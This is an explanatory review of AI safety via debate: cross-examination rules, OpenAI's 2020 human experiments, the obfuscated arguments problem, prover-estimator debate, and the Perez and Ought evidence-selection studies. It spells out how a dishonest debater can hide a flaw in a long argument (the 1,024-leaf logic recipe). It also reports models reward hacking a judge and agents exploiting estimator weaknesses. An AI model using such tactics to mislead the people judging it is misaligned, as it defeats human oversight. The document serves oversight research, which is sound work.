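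At first, the honest debater can handle this. Only one halfway snapshot follows from the starting point, and only one leads to the false result. These two snapshots must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and then knows which half to attack. A round later, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Exponentially many snapshots could fit each description, so the dishonest debater can always claim to have meant one that makes the half under attack correct.

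With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent from the start of the debate for any bit of any snapshot. If the copy would answer consistently, its answers define a complete, unwritten record of the computation. The record ends in a false result, so it must contain a wrong step, which the honest debater can find by repeated halving. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. The dishonest debater must either accept those bits, in which case the judge sees the error, or contradict the copy about at least one of them, which the honest debater can show by asking the copy again.

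The proof assumes that the copy knows nothing about the later debate. It also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict how the copy will answer, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 result.

A reader objected to the second assumption, arguing that if two copies of the same person were each given a puzzle, each would work on their own and know little about the other's. Someone replied in the same discussion that the debaters should share their internal activity as well as their trained parameters, for example by being one model consulted twice, but admitted that a fair amount about this was uncertain.

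Later theorists have kept cross-examination but dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), both debaters and the judge can question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with one another. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. For a computation of T steps, the debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the judge's grows with the logarithm of T. However, the theorem covers problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a much smaller class than NEXP.

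*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a related protocol for computations that involve chance. One debater states the probability of each successive bit, and the cross-examiner either accepts it or stops the debate to dispute it. If the cross-examiner never does so, the first debater wins.

Barnes and colleagues also doubted that debate with cross-examination has an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot agree on one in secret. Because the players are copies, the opponents can predict and beat any move that a teammate can predict and match. A dishonest debater under cross-examination similarly benefits from giving answers that its own copies will repeat but the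 opponent's copy cannot predict. The team thought this might make AI training strange or unstable.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Developers can save a copy of an AI model in the middle of a debate. Since this is impossible with people, the team needed rules that would give human debaters roughly the same incentives as a model that can be copied.

One substitute was backtracking. If a debater gives an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the opponent can return the debate to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there, with the opponent free to make different moves. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, both must have been able to predict every answer they needed, which has the same effect as making them commit to those answers at the beginning.

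Backtracking works only if people play in good faith. A debater about to lose could keep sending the debate back to an earlier round and never let it finish. By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano were telling debaters to discuss in advance how they would answer as many questions as possible, so that surprises would be rare. Relying on good faith seems reasonable when the aim is only to imitate a mechanism that AI models could use properly. But the team was also looking for people who would do anything to win, and it is hard to ask the same people to cooperate on backtracking.

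The other substitute used two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two, Alice and Bob, debate. They can write notes about what they mean, which both of them see but the judge does not. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads everything, including both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The idea is that a tailored answer will look different from one given by someone who doesn't know what would be convenient.

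Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and readers quickly found problems. Alice's partner will be right half the time by guessing, so a dishonest debater who expects to lose the main debate has a reason to challenge immediately, even if a wrong guess means losing. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success. Challenges also leak information, because the partner reads the whole debate and may learn something useful for later. If the rules allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from using it.

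Readers also suggested fixes to the rule. One proposed that Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner answered differently. But then she could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer yes to everything. Someone proposed randomly reversing the question so that yes would not always mean the same thing, but this works only for questions that are easy to reverse.

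In the version Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the cross-examination directly, with no guessing. This removes the 50% chance of winning a baseless challenge and gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean. But a teammate is not a copy of the debater, so two honest people may still understand the same sentence differently, which could look like a lie to the judge.

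### The rules added in 2020

By the end of 2020, the team had found several other ways for dishonest debaters to exploit the structured format and added a rule against each.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every claim in an argument is true, but together they mislead | Each round includes a question about which answer its claims support |
| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false | The judge decides which answer is better |
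| A debater returns to the same question again and again | Choosing the subject of the next round costs part of the score |
| A debater gains by overstating how certain something is | The score depends on the probability that each debater states |
| A debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which | Each answer takes the opponent's earlier answers as given |

Under the rule about misleading arguments, if the opponent's claims are all true, the honest debater can make the next round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in this round. Barnes and Christiano called this a meta-debate question. In that round, the honest debater can explain why the opponent's claims do not support the conclusion.

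Judges compare answers because truth is a difficult standard to apply. Barnes and Christiano gave an example from philosophy, "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it's unclear whether the sentence is false or makes no claim. In the new format, debaters support their positions with smaller questions and answers, and the opponent can propose a better answer to any of those questions. The judge can then prefer "France has no king" without deciding whether the original sentence was false.

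When each debater has an equal chance of choosing the next subject, a dishonest one can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. The new rule addresses this by having both debaters say, at the end of each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next subject. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

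Barnes told Filan that this should favour honesty. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can give up points several times to reach it, and will recover them by winning. A dishonest debater who searches an honest argument will never find a mistake and will lose points by trying. Letting the judge choose where to look would bring back the guessing of the free-text debates. Losing points also discourages debaters from prolonging a debate to avoid defeat. Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, since nobody could use a method that usually ended in a draw.

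The scoring rule deals with claims that are uncertain even to experts. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, given what the debaters know. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A model trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate.

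Barnes and Christiano proposed a proper scoring rule instead, which is a way of awarding points that gives people the highest expected score for stating the probability they really believe. A common version takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the actual outcome. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater does better by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, the honest debater had given that outcome a probability of 2% and the dishonest debater only 0.01%, so the honest debater does better by ln(200), or about 5.3. The honest debater's average advantage is

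0.02 × 5.298 − 0.98 × 0.020 ≈ 0.086.

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. The honest debater still loses 98% of individual comparisons, but the rare wins are large enough to outweigh the losses. The rule works only if developers train the models to maximise their average score rather than their number of wins.

Conditioning deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose the dishonest debater makes two claims, A and B, which would together prove the honest debater wrong. The honest debater is confident for other reasons that the conclusion is false, so at least one of the claims must be false, but doesn't know which. Giving each a probability of 50% leaves out the most important point, that they cannot both be true. Under the new rule, the honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

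### Evidence that the rules helped

The support for these rules consists of theory and practical examples. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems promising in several practical examples", and in 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the problems of ambiguity and of debates that focused on the wrong thing. They may be right, since they had watched the debates closely and knew how the old ones had failed, but they published no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without any of the rules. In their analysis of the iceberg debate, they predicted that an honest debater "should be able to reliably win" after cross-examination.

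The team added rules whenever it found a new problem, so later debates differed from earlier ones in many ways at once, and it would also have been hard to tell which rules mattered. The rules became harder to learn, too. In the August 2020 advertisement for dishonest debaters, Barnes called them "somewhat complicated" and said that honest debaters should win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised the honest strategy a bit. If an untrained honest debater lost, the cause might have been the protocol or the debater's unfamiliarity with it.

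Most of the rules also depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Cross-examination helps the honest debater choose which of two claims to attack only if they can tell which one the answer makes false. Paying to choose the next subject helps only a debater who knows where to look. Barnes and colleagues had already suspected in their first write-up that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand.

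## OpenAI's 2020 finding that an argument can hide its flaw from both debaters

One of the OpenAI team's debates was about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes, who played both sides, was confident that, ignoring friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. But the other side also had a good argument, based on the Bernoulli principle. According to this principle, the pressure in a flowing liquid is lower where the liquid moves faster, as long as it stays at the same height and loses no energy. This suggested that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther. Barnes accepted each step and still thought the conclusion was wrong, but could not find the mistake when playing the honest debater.

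In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues reported that sometimes neither debater could find the flaw in an argument, and they described this as the next problem they had to solve. Under their rules, the judge treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win, or at least force a draw, with an argument that confused both sides. A judge might have preferred the simpler perpetual-motion argument, but the researchers did not want to rely on that, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two whole arguments.

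OpenAI's second example resembles counting primes by repeatedly halving a range. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for one huge range and can count exactly in tiny ranges, but can only estimate the totals in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. At the first split they add about 4 to the estimate for each half, at the next about 2 for each quarter, and so on. The honest debater has only the same estimates, so they must guess which part to dispute. After 20 splits there are about a million tiny ranges, and only about eight of the claims about them are wrong, so the honest debater will almost certainly end up disputing a correct one.

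### What the judge sees

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that the problem was general, and they called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few wrong steps are enough to make the argument fail, but it has so many steps that checking at random is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

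The judge cannot simply reject obfuscated arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and may also fail if a few of its steps are wrong. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, though they can't tell where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls trustworthy and the other calls flawed, and neither can point to a flaw. Checking a step hardly helps, because the step will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

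The honest debater could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake in the honest argument if there had been one. But this may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. They may also know it only from long experience with similar problems, which they cannot pass on to the judge in a debate.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

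### One false statement in 1,024

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to construct an argument whose flaw is hidden from both debaters. The statement "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, as far as either debater can tell, and claims both A and "A implies F". Together these claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but neither debater knows which.

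If the honest debater disputes A, the dishonest debater picks another 50% statement, B, and defends A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If the honest debater disputes "A implies F", the dishonest debater does the same with a third statement, C. There are now four claims at the bottom of the argument (its leaves). Whatever the truth about A, B and C, exactly one leaf is false:

| A is | and | so the only false leaf is |
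|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. The debater can split every leaf again in the same way. Splitting a true claim gives two true claims, and splitting a false one gives one true claim and one false claim, so there is never more than one false leaf. After ten levels there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater can define every statement precisely and never contradict themselves.

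A judge might be suspicious of claims this strange, but Barnes and Christiano also described a version for ordinary subjects. The dishonest debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process. Eventually they either are defending something true or have collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

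Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes, and finding those primes is far beyond anyone's ability. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't always tell which, because anyone who could would be able to find the factors. If the honest debater says only that one of the claims must be false, the dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof must be wrong, without knowing which.

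They thought this example was too easy and did not expect it to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long. Judges might also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a famously hard problem. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such warning sign.

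### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published three as tree diagrams, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each answer in a tree rests on answers to smaller questions below it. They knew of no easier way to find the mistake than to check every question in the tree. At each early fork, it was unclear which branch contained the mistake.

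The researchers compared obfuscated arguments with honest ones, hoping to find a difference that a judge could use. An obfuscated argument may not reflect how the debater reached their belief, but this is often true of honest arguments too, because an expert often gets to an answer by intuition and shortcuts and has to build a different argument for a layperson. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step, but so were the honest ones. Two honest arguments already contained about 30 questions each, with less than half of the tree filled in.

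In the honest trees, the judge also had to decide between debaters who hardly disagreed by the time they reached the leaves. The largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Small doubts matter because they compound. If an argument has 30 independent steps and needs all of them, 99% confidence in each gives 74% confidence in the conclusion, while 96% confidence in each gives only 29%.

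An honest argument about the three icebergs ran to more than 20 questions before a single branch reached a leaf. The researchers thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular question, because the argument had not allowed for the Wikipedia quotations that would be available. The debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

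The evidence for this is a set of examples that the team built and judged itself. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with several such arguments and "eyeballed them". Barnes felt pessimistic, but did not think the team had established the problem in a way that should convince others.

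Barnes also suggested that flawed arguments might be easier to spot in familiar subjects. In a debate about mechanics, Barnes might be suspicious of an argument that added up forces when considering energy would be simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would not know what a normal argument looks like. The problem may therefore be worst in the subjects the judge knows least about, where people would also need debate most.

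The team found examples of the tactic in the free-text debates, but had trouble telling how serious it was there either, because dishonest debaters could already escape by being vague or changing the subject.

### What the team concluded

The earlier theorems had suggested that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps people can understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano thought this was too optimistic. A judge cannot rely on debaters with limited computing power to find the flaws in large arguments. The judge can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

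The researchers concluded that debate between debaters with realistic computing power could solve only problems in the complexity class MA. For these problems, someone can write out a proof of manageable length that a judge, who may make random choices, can check quickly. Most theorists believe MA is no larger than NP, which the judge in the original analogy could handle without any debate. Debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to understand alone, but the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model.

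Barnes and Christiano thought this limit had caused serious problems in their human experiments. An expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. The expert uses concepts that make the problem simple, and trusts them because they have worked before.

A reader suggested that each debater first write out a full argument in language the judge could understand, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported or contradictory passage. The reply was that this works, and is close to how the team would probably run debates in practice, but only when the whole argument is short enough to write down, which is again the MA limit. If there is enough time to check every step, the debaters can write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate human judgement look for mistakes.

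Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which one debater writes out an entire computation, works within this limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, explains how much more a debater must write as a result. Suppose a model reaches an answer in a thousand steps that no person could judge, and each step breaks down into a thousand smaller ones that a person could judge. The full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the debater writes out the thousand large steps, the opponent picks one, and the debater expands only that one, so the debater writes two thousand steps in total. But this works only if the opponent knows which step to pick, so the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

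Another reader thought the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious. But the honest debater may be unable to explain the suspicion. A physicist who has solved many similar problems might feel that an approach makes a problem messy, but a judge who has not solved them cannot check that feeling.

Barnes told Filan that new rules could not fix this problem and that it needed "a completely different approach". One debater might say that considering energy usually works better than adding up forces, and the other might disagree. In theory they could debate how well each method did on half of all the problems they have ever seen, then on a quarter, and so on, but in practice neither will remember those results.

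The approach Barnes and Christiano had in mind is now called imitative generalisation. Developers would search for a set of written rules that fit the training data and that people find plausible, instead of asking a model to justify a rule of thumb in every debate. For example, a model might learn to recognise huskies by the snow in the background of its training photographs. People who know nothing about dog breeds could still judge a rule about fur and ears more believable than one about snow. Barnes did not think they had a version that would work yet.

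Barnes and Christiano concluded that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to investigate these questions than more human experiments. By the 2021 interview, Barnes was no longer working on debate. OpenAI's human experiments had ended after identifying a specific reason why debate might fail, but nobody had measured how often it does.

### Prover-estimator debate

The first theoretical idea for a remedy was to test whether a debater could answer the questions in their own argument. If the dishonest debater claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factors in a certain range, the honest debater can multiply two primes they chose and ask a fresh copy of the opponent about the product. If the copy denies that the product has factors, the honest debater can produce them. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this requires the honest debater to invent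 problems with known solutions that look exactly like the real ones. For some kinds of problem, inventing such an example is as hard as solving a real one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say it didn't know. That answer would count against the opponent only if the two problems were equally hard, and the researchers did not know how to establish that.

They had more success with a different protocol, which they published in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the debaters different jobs. The prover gives an answer and argues for it. The estimator does not have to find a flaw and only states probabilities. A debate works as follows:

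1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator states how likely those claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
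5. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Each round compares the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. The last round compares it with the person's judgement instead. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of any error and loses points for getting it wrong. The estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's.

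The logic example shows how this deals with obfuscation. The estimator can give F a probability of zero, A a probability of 50%, and each of the four leaves a probability of 75%. These estimates are consistent because exactly one leaf is false and nobody knows which. If the prover picks a leaf and claims that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 in the three out of four cases where the leaf is true and loses 0.75 in the one case where it is false, for an average of zero. With 1,024 leaves, the prover usually gains about a thousandth of a point and very occasionally loses almost a whole point, so the average is still zero. Under the old rules the honest debater had to find the flaw, but now the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, the prover gains nothing on average by hiding it.

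Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if two conditions hold. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. They also proved that for any prover who sometimes gives wrong answers, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of answers that are right. This second result requires neither condition, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. An unstable argument can therefore cause the protocol to reject a true answer, but it does not let a prover gain by lying.

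They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. In an argument that needs all of its steps, ρ equals the number of steps.

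This makes a large difference to the number of debates needed for training. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, so developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. Suppose every claim rests on three smaller ones, all true, and there are ten rounds. If each claim needs all three, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is about 59,000, which is no better than choosing at random what to check. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is 1.5 and ρ^d is about 58. The protocol is efficient for conclusions that rest on several independent pieces of evidence, but not for a long chain of reasoning such as a mathematical proof. For mathematics, the researchers suggest debaters could instead write proofs that a computer can check.

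The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so each round can include only a few. The guarantees also hold only on average, so the judge may not be able to tell who is right in a particular debate. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found that an error in the original definition of stability had undermined the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof.

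### How much the new protocol changes

Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. Someone asked in reply whether Barnes had already assumed that the difficulty lay in getting true answers accepted, since otherwise the proof that dishonest provers can be defeated would be significant news. Barnes had assumed this, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting long honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

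The researchers behind the protocol did not claim to have shown that most questions have stable arguments, so the disagreement is mainly about how important the result is. That depends on whether experts can usually support what they know with independent lines of evidence, or whether much of it can reach a layperson only through a long chain of steps. The protocol removes much of the problem in the first case and little in the second, but neither side can yet say which is true.

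Barnes has also become less certain of the original finding. In the same discussion, Barnes considered it plausible that the recipe for obfuscating any claim does not work in general, and that the honest debaters at OpenAI had used the wrong tactics. They might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. In the iceberg example, an honest debater could argue from the weight of the displaced water and separately from moving the air bubble to the top of the ice. A judge who was unsure of one argument could still rely on the other.

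Theorists were still working on the problem in late 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published that October, describes prover-estimator debate as a solution only for problems with sufficiently stable arguments and proposes another protocol.

Researchers have also begun the machine-learning experiments that Barnes and Christiano recommended, with mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to earn high scores from the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. When they trained models to debate, both scores and accuracy rose. This is encouraging for debate in general, but it does not show how the models would handle an obfuscated argument.

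In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator games directly and got worse results. Their agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. The theorem guarantees that a good enough estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find one.

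## Judging claims about a text from selected quotations, 2019–2020

OpenAI's team tried questions about a text in 2019 before settling on physics. Around the same time, two other groups tested how well people can judge claims about a text when they see only quotations from it. Quotations give the judge some facts that neither side can invent, which was one of Irving and Askell's requirements for a good test. But whoever picks the quotations also decides which parts of the text the judge doesn't see.

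### One sentence for each answer

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had programs select the quotations and people judge them. The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE questions are about articles and stories and have four possible answers, while DREAM questions are about dialogues and have three. Teachers had written the wrong answers to be plausible. Their plausibility mattered because on SQuAD, a set of questions without ready-made wrong answers, the programs could find convincing evidence only for the right answer.

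The researchers first trained a model to answer the questions from the full passage. They then assigned each possible answer a program that looked for the sentence that would make the model most confident in that answer if it replaced the passage. Some programs tried every sentence and kept the best, and others learned to predict a sentence's effect without trying it.

To find out whether the same sentences would convince people, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, at about $15 an hour, to answer 100 questions from each collection. They removed workers who did badly on sample questions and paid a bonus for above-average accuracy.

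In the first test, each worker saw the question, the possible answers and one sentence from the text, which a program had picked to support one of the answers. With the best program on RACE, people chose the right answer 74.6% of the time when they saw the sentence for it, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. Seeing the sentence for a wrong answer roughly doubled how often they chose that answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. Sentences picked by people had almost the same effect.

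In the second test, workers saw the sentences for all the answers together, in the order they appear in the passage. They read about a fifth of the text and kept about 90% of the accuracy they had with all of it:

| | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentences shown, out of the full passage | 3.3 of 18.2 | 2.4 of 12.2 |
| Accuracy with no passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Accuracy with the best program's sentences | 73.2% | 83.8% |
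| Accuracy with the full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

One RACE question asks what causes many big fires. The right answer is carelessness, and the wrong answers are cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start on their own. The passage mentions a lighted cigarette thrown from a car, a broken bottle on dry grass, and wet hay that catches fire by itself. For each answer, a program found a sentence that led people to choose that answer when they saw only that sentence. People who saw all four sentences chose carelessness.

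Debate is supposed to produce this kind of result, and Perez and colleagues pointed out that selecting evidence for rival answers can be seen as a form of debate. It is a very limited form, though, because the programs made no arguments and all picked their sentences at the same time, so none could respond to another's choice.

The rivalry between answers probably didn't help much either. People who were shown the sentences most similar to the question, chosen without regard to the possible answers, were 69.7% accurate on RACE and 79.1% accurate on DREAM. Only one of the eight programs that picked sentences for particular answers beat this on both collections, and its margin on RACE was 0.2 percentage points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading a few relevant sentences. New York University researchers found in 2022 that snippets selected by people also helped readers of much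 longer passages.

Accuracy may also depend on how persuasive the case for the wrong answers is. Two of the programs chose their sentences using the language model BERT, one with a smaller version and the other with a larger one. On DREAM, the larger version's sentences were better at persuading people of wrong answers (38.7% against 34.6%) and slightly worse at persuading them of right ones. When people saw the sentences for all the answers, they were right 75.0% of the time with the larger version's sentences and 83.8% with the smaller version's.

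### Ought's move from a game to written arguments

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to know whether people who each read very little of a text can judge it together. It started with a game about music reviews, described in its *What we do and why* (2019). The judge could read at most 650 characters and had to choose between two answers about what a reviewer thought of an album. Each answer came from an expert who could read the whole review, but one expert was trying to deceive the judge. Neither expert could lie about a quotation or its position in the text.

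The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave two rival answers to each, and a new judge chose between them in the same way, so the game was hard to finish. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 such questions for more than two months without settling the original question. Ought had hoped that players would discover good general strategies for questioning the experts, but they mostly found tricks specific to the rules or the reviews. Deceptive experts also sometimes won because someone made an avoidable mistake.

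Ought said it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Rohin Shah, summarizing the work in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions. Ought decided to test smaller pieces of the problem, beginning with short arguments that experts would write in advance.

### Film reviews and claim trees

Ought published the resulting experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The texts were film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. Ought called each written argument a claim tree, and the experiment worked as follows:

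1. An expert reads a review and writes a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert must be at least 90% sure whether the claim is true or false.
2. The same expert argues for the claim, even if it is false. The argument consists of several subclaims, each with supporting quotes from the review.
3. A second expert, who has also read the review, adds rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step.
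4. Judges who have not read the review each see one step. Some see the subclaims and say how likely the main claim is if all of them are true. Others see the quotes for one subclaim and say how likely that subclaim is.
5. The method classifies the main claim as true only if every step passes.

Ought tested each argument at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and rebuttal quotes, but no subclaims. At depth 2, they saw the full tree.

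In debate, one judge normally reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. In this experiment, a fixed rule combined separate judgments of each step, and nobody judged a whole argument. Judges could not ask questions, and the first expert could not answer the rebuttals. Because judges check every step, a false claim can fail even if the second expert doesn't know where the argument goes wrong, whereas in OpenAI's structured debates the honest debater had to find the flaw. But checking every step is practical only for small arguments, and the full trees averaged 4.2 steps.

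### How accurate the judges were

The experts wrote 51 claim trees, and Ought's main analysis covers the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, getting 20 of the 51 right when they had to say whether it was true or false. In this respect the claims were better test material than the RACE questions, which people could answer correctly about half the time without seeing the passage, compared with 25% for random guessing.

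Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined their ratings. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its ratings exceeded a chosen threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 20%, 64%, 70% and 80%. The step fails with the 1st percentile (about 21%) and a threshold of 29%, passes with the 25th percentile (53%) and a threshold of 50%, and fails with the median (67%) and a threshold of 75%. Ought's accuracy with these three settings was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55, respectively.

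Ought chose its main settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the combination that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80% of the accepted claims were true. The results were:

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
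| Claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include the two trees that Ought left out of the third. Fitting the settings afterwards makes the method look better than it is, because among many combinations some will suit a particular set of 50 claims by luck. The fitted figure for the bare claim, 0.55, is therefore a fairer comparison than the 20 correct guesses out of 51. The results also show little sign that subclaims helped, with 34 of 49 verdicts correct at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1.

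The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so one sceptical judge could get an entire argument rejected. This probably worked because the other judges were too trusting. For most steps, their average rating was above 50% even when the claim was false. But this setting also rejected more than half of the true claims.

Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its own employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and had instructions to pick claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

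### Quotes that other quotes cannot correct

The mistakes are more informative than the overall accuracy. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two genuine quotes, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes will naturally picture teenagers, but Ebert, the reviewer, was using "kids" and "brats" for immature adults in their twenties.

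Someone who reads the whole review can work this out from various remarks, including one that shows a member of the group is a college graduate. The second expert had only 200 characters for rebuttal quotes, and a quote about the graduate would not show how old the others were. In Ought's description of the general pattern, a false claim S is likely given only a quote q, with P(S | q) > 0.6, but unlikely given both the quote and the full text t, with P(S | q, t) < 0.1. Sometimes a slightly longer quote of perhaps 300 characters would correct the impression. In other cases no short extract would, because the evidence against the claim is spread across a review of about 5,000 characters.

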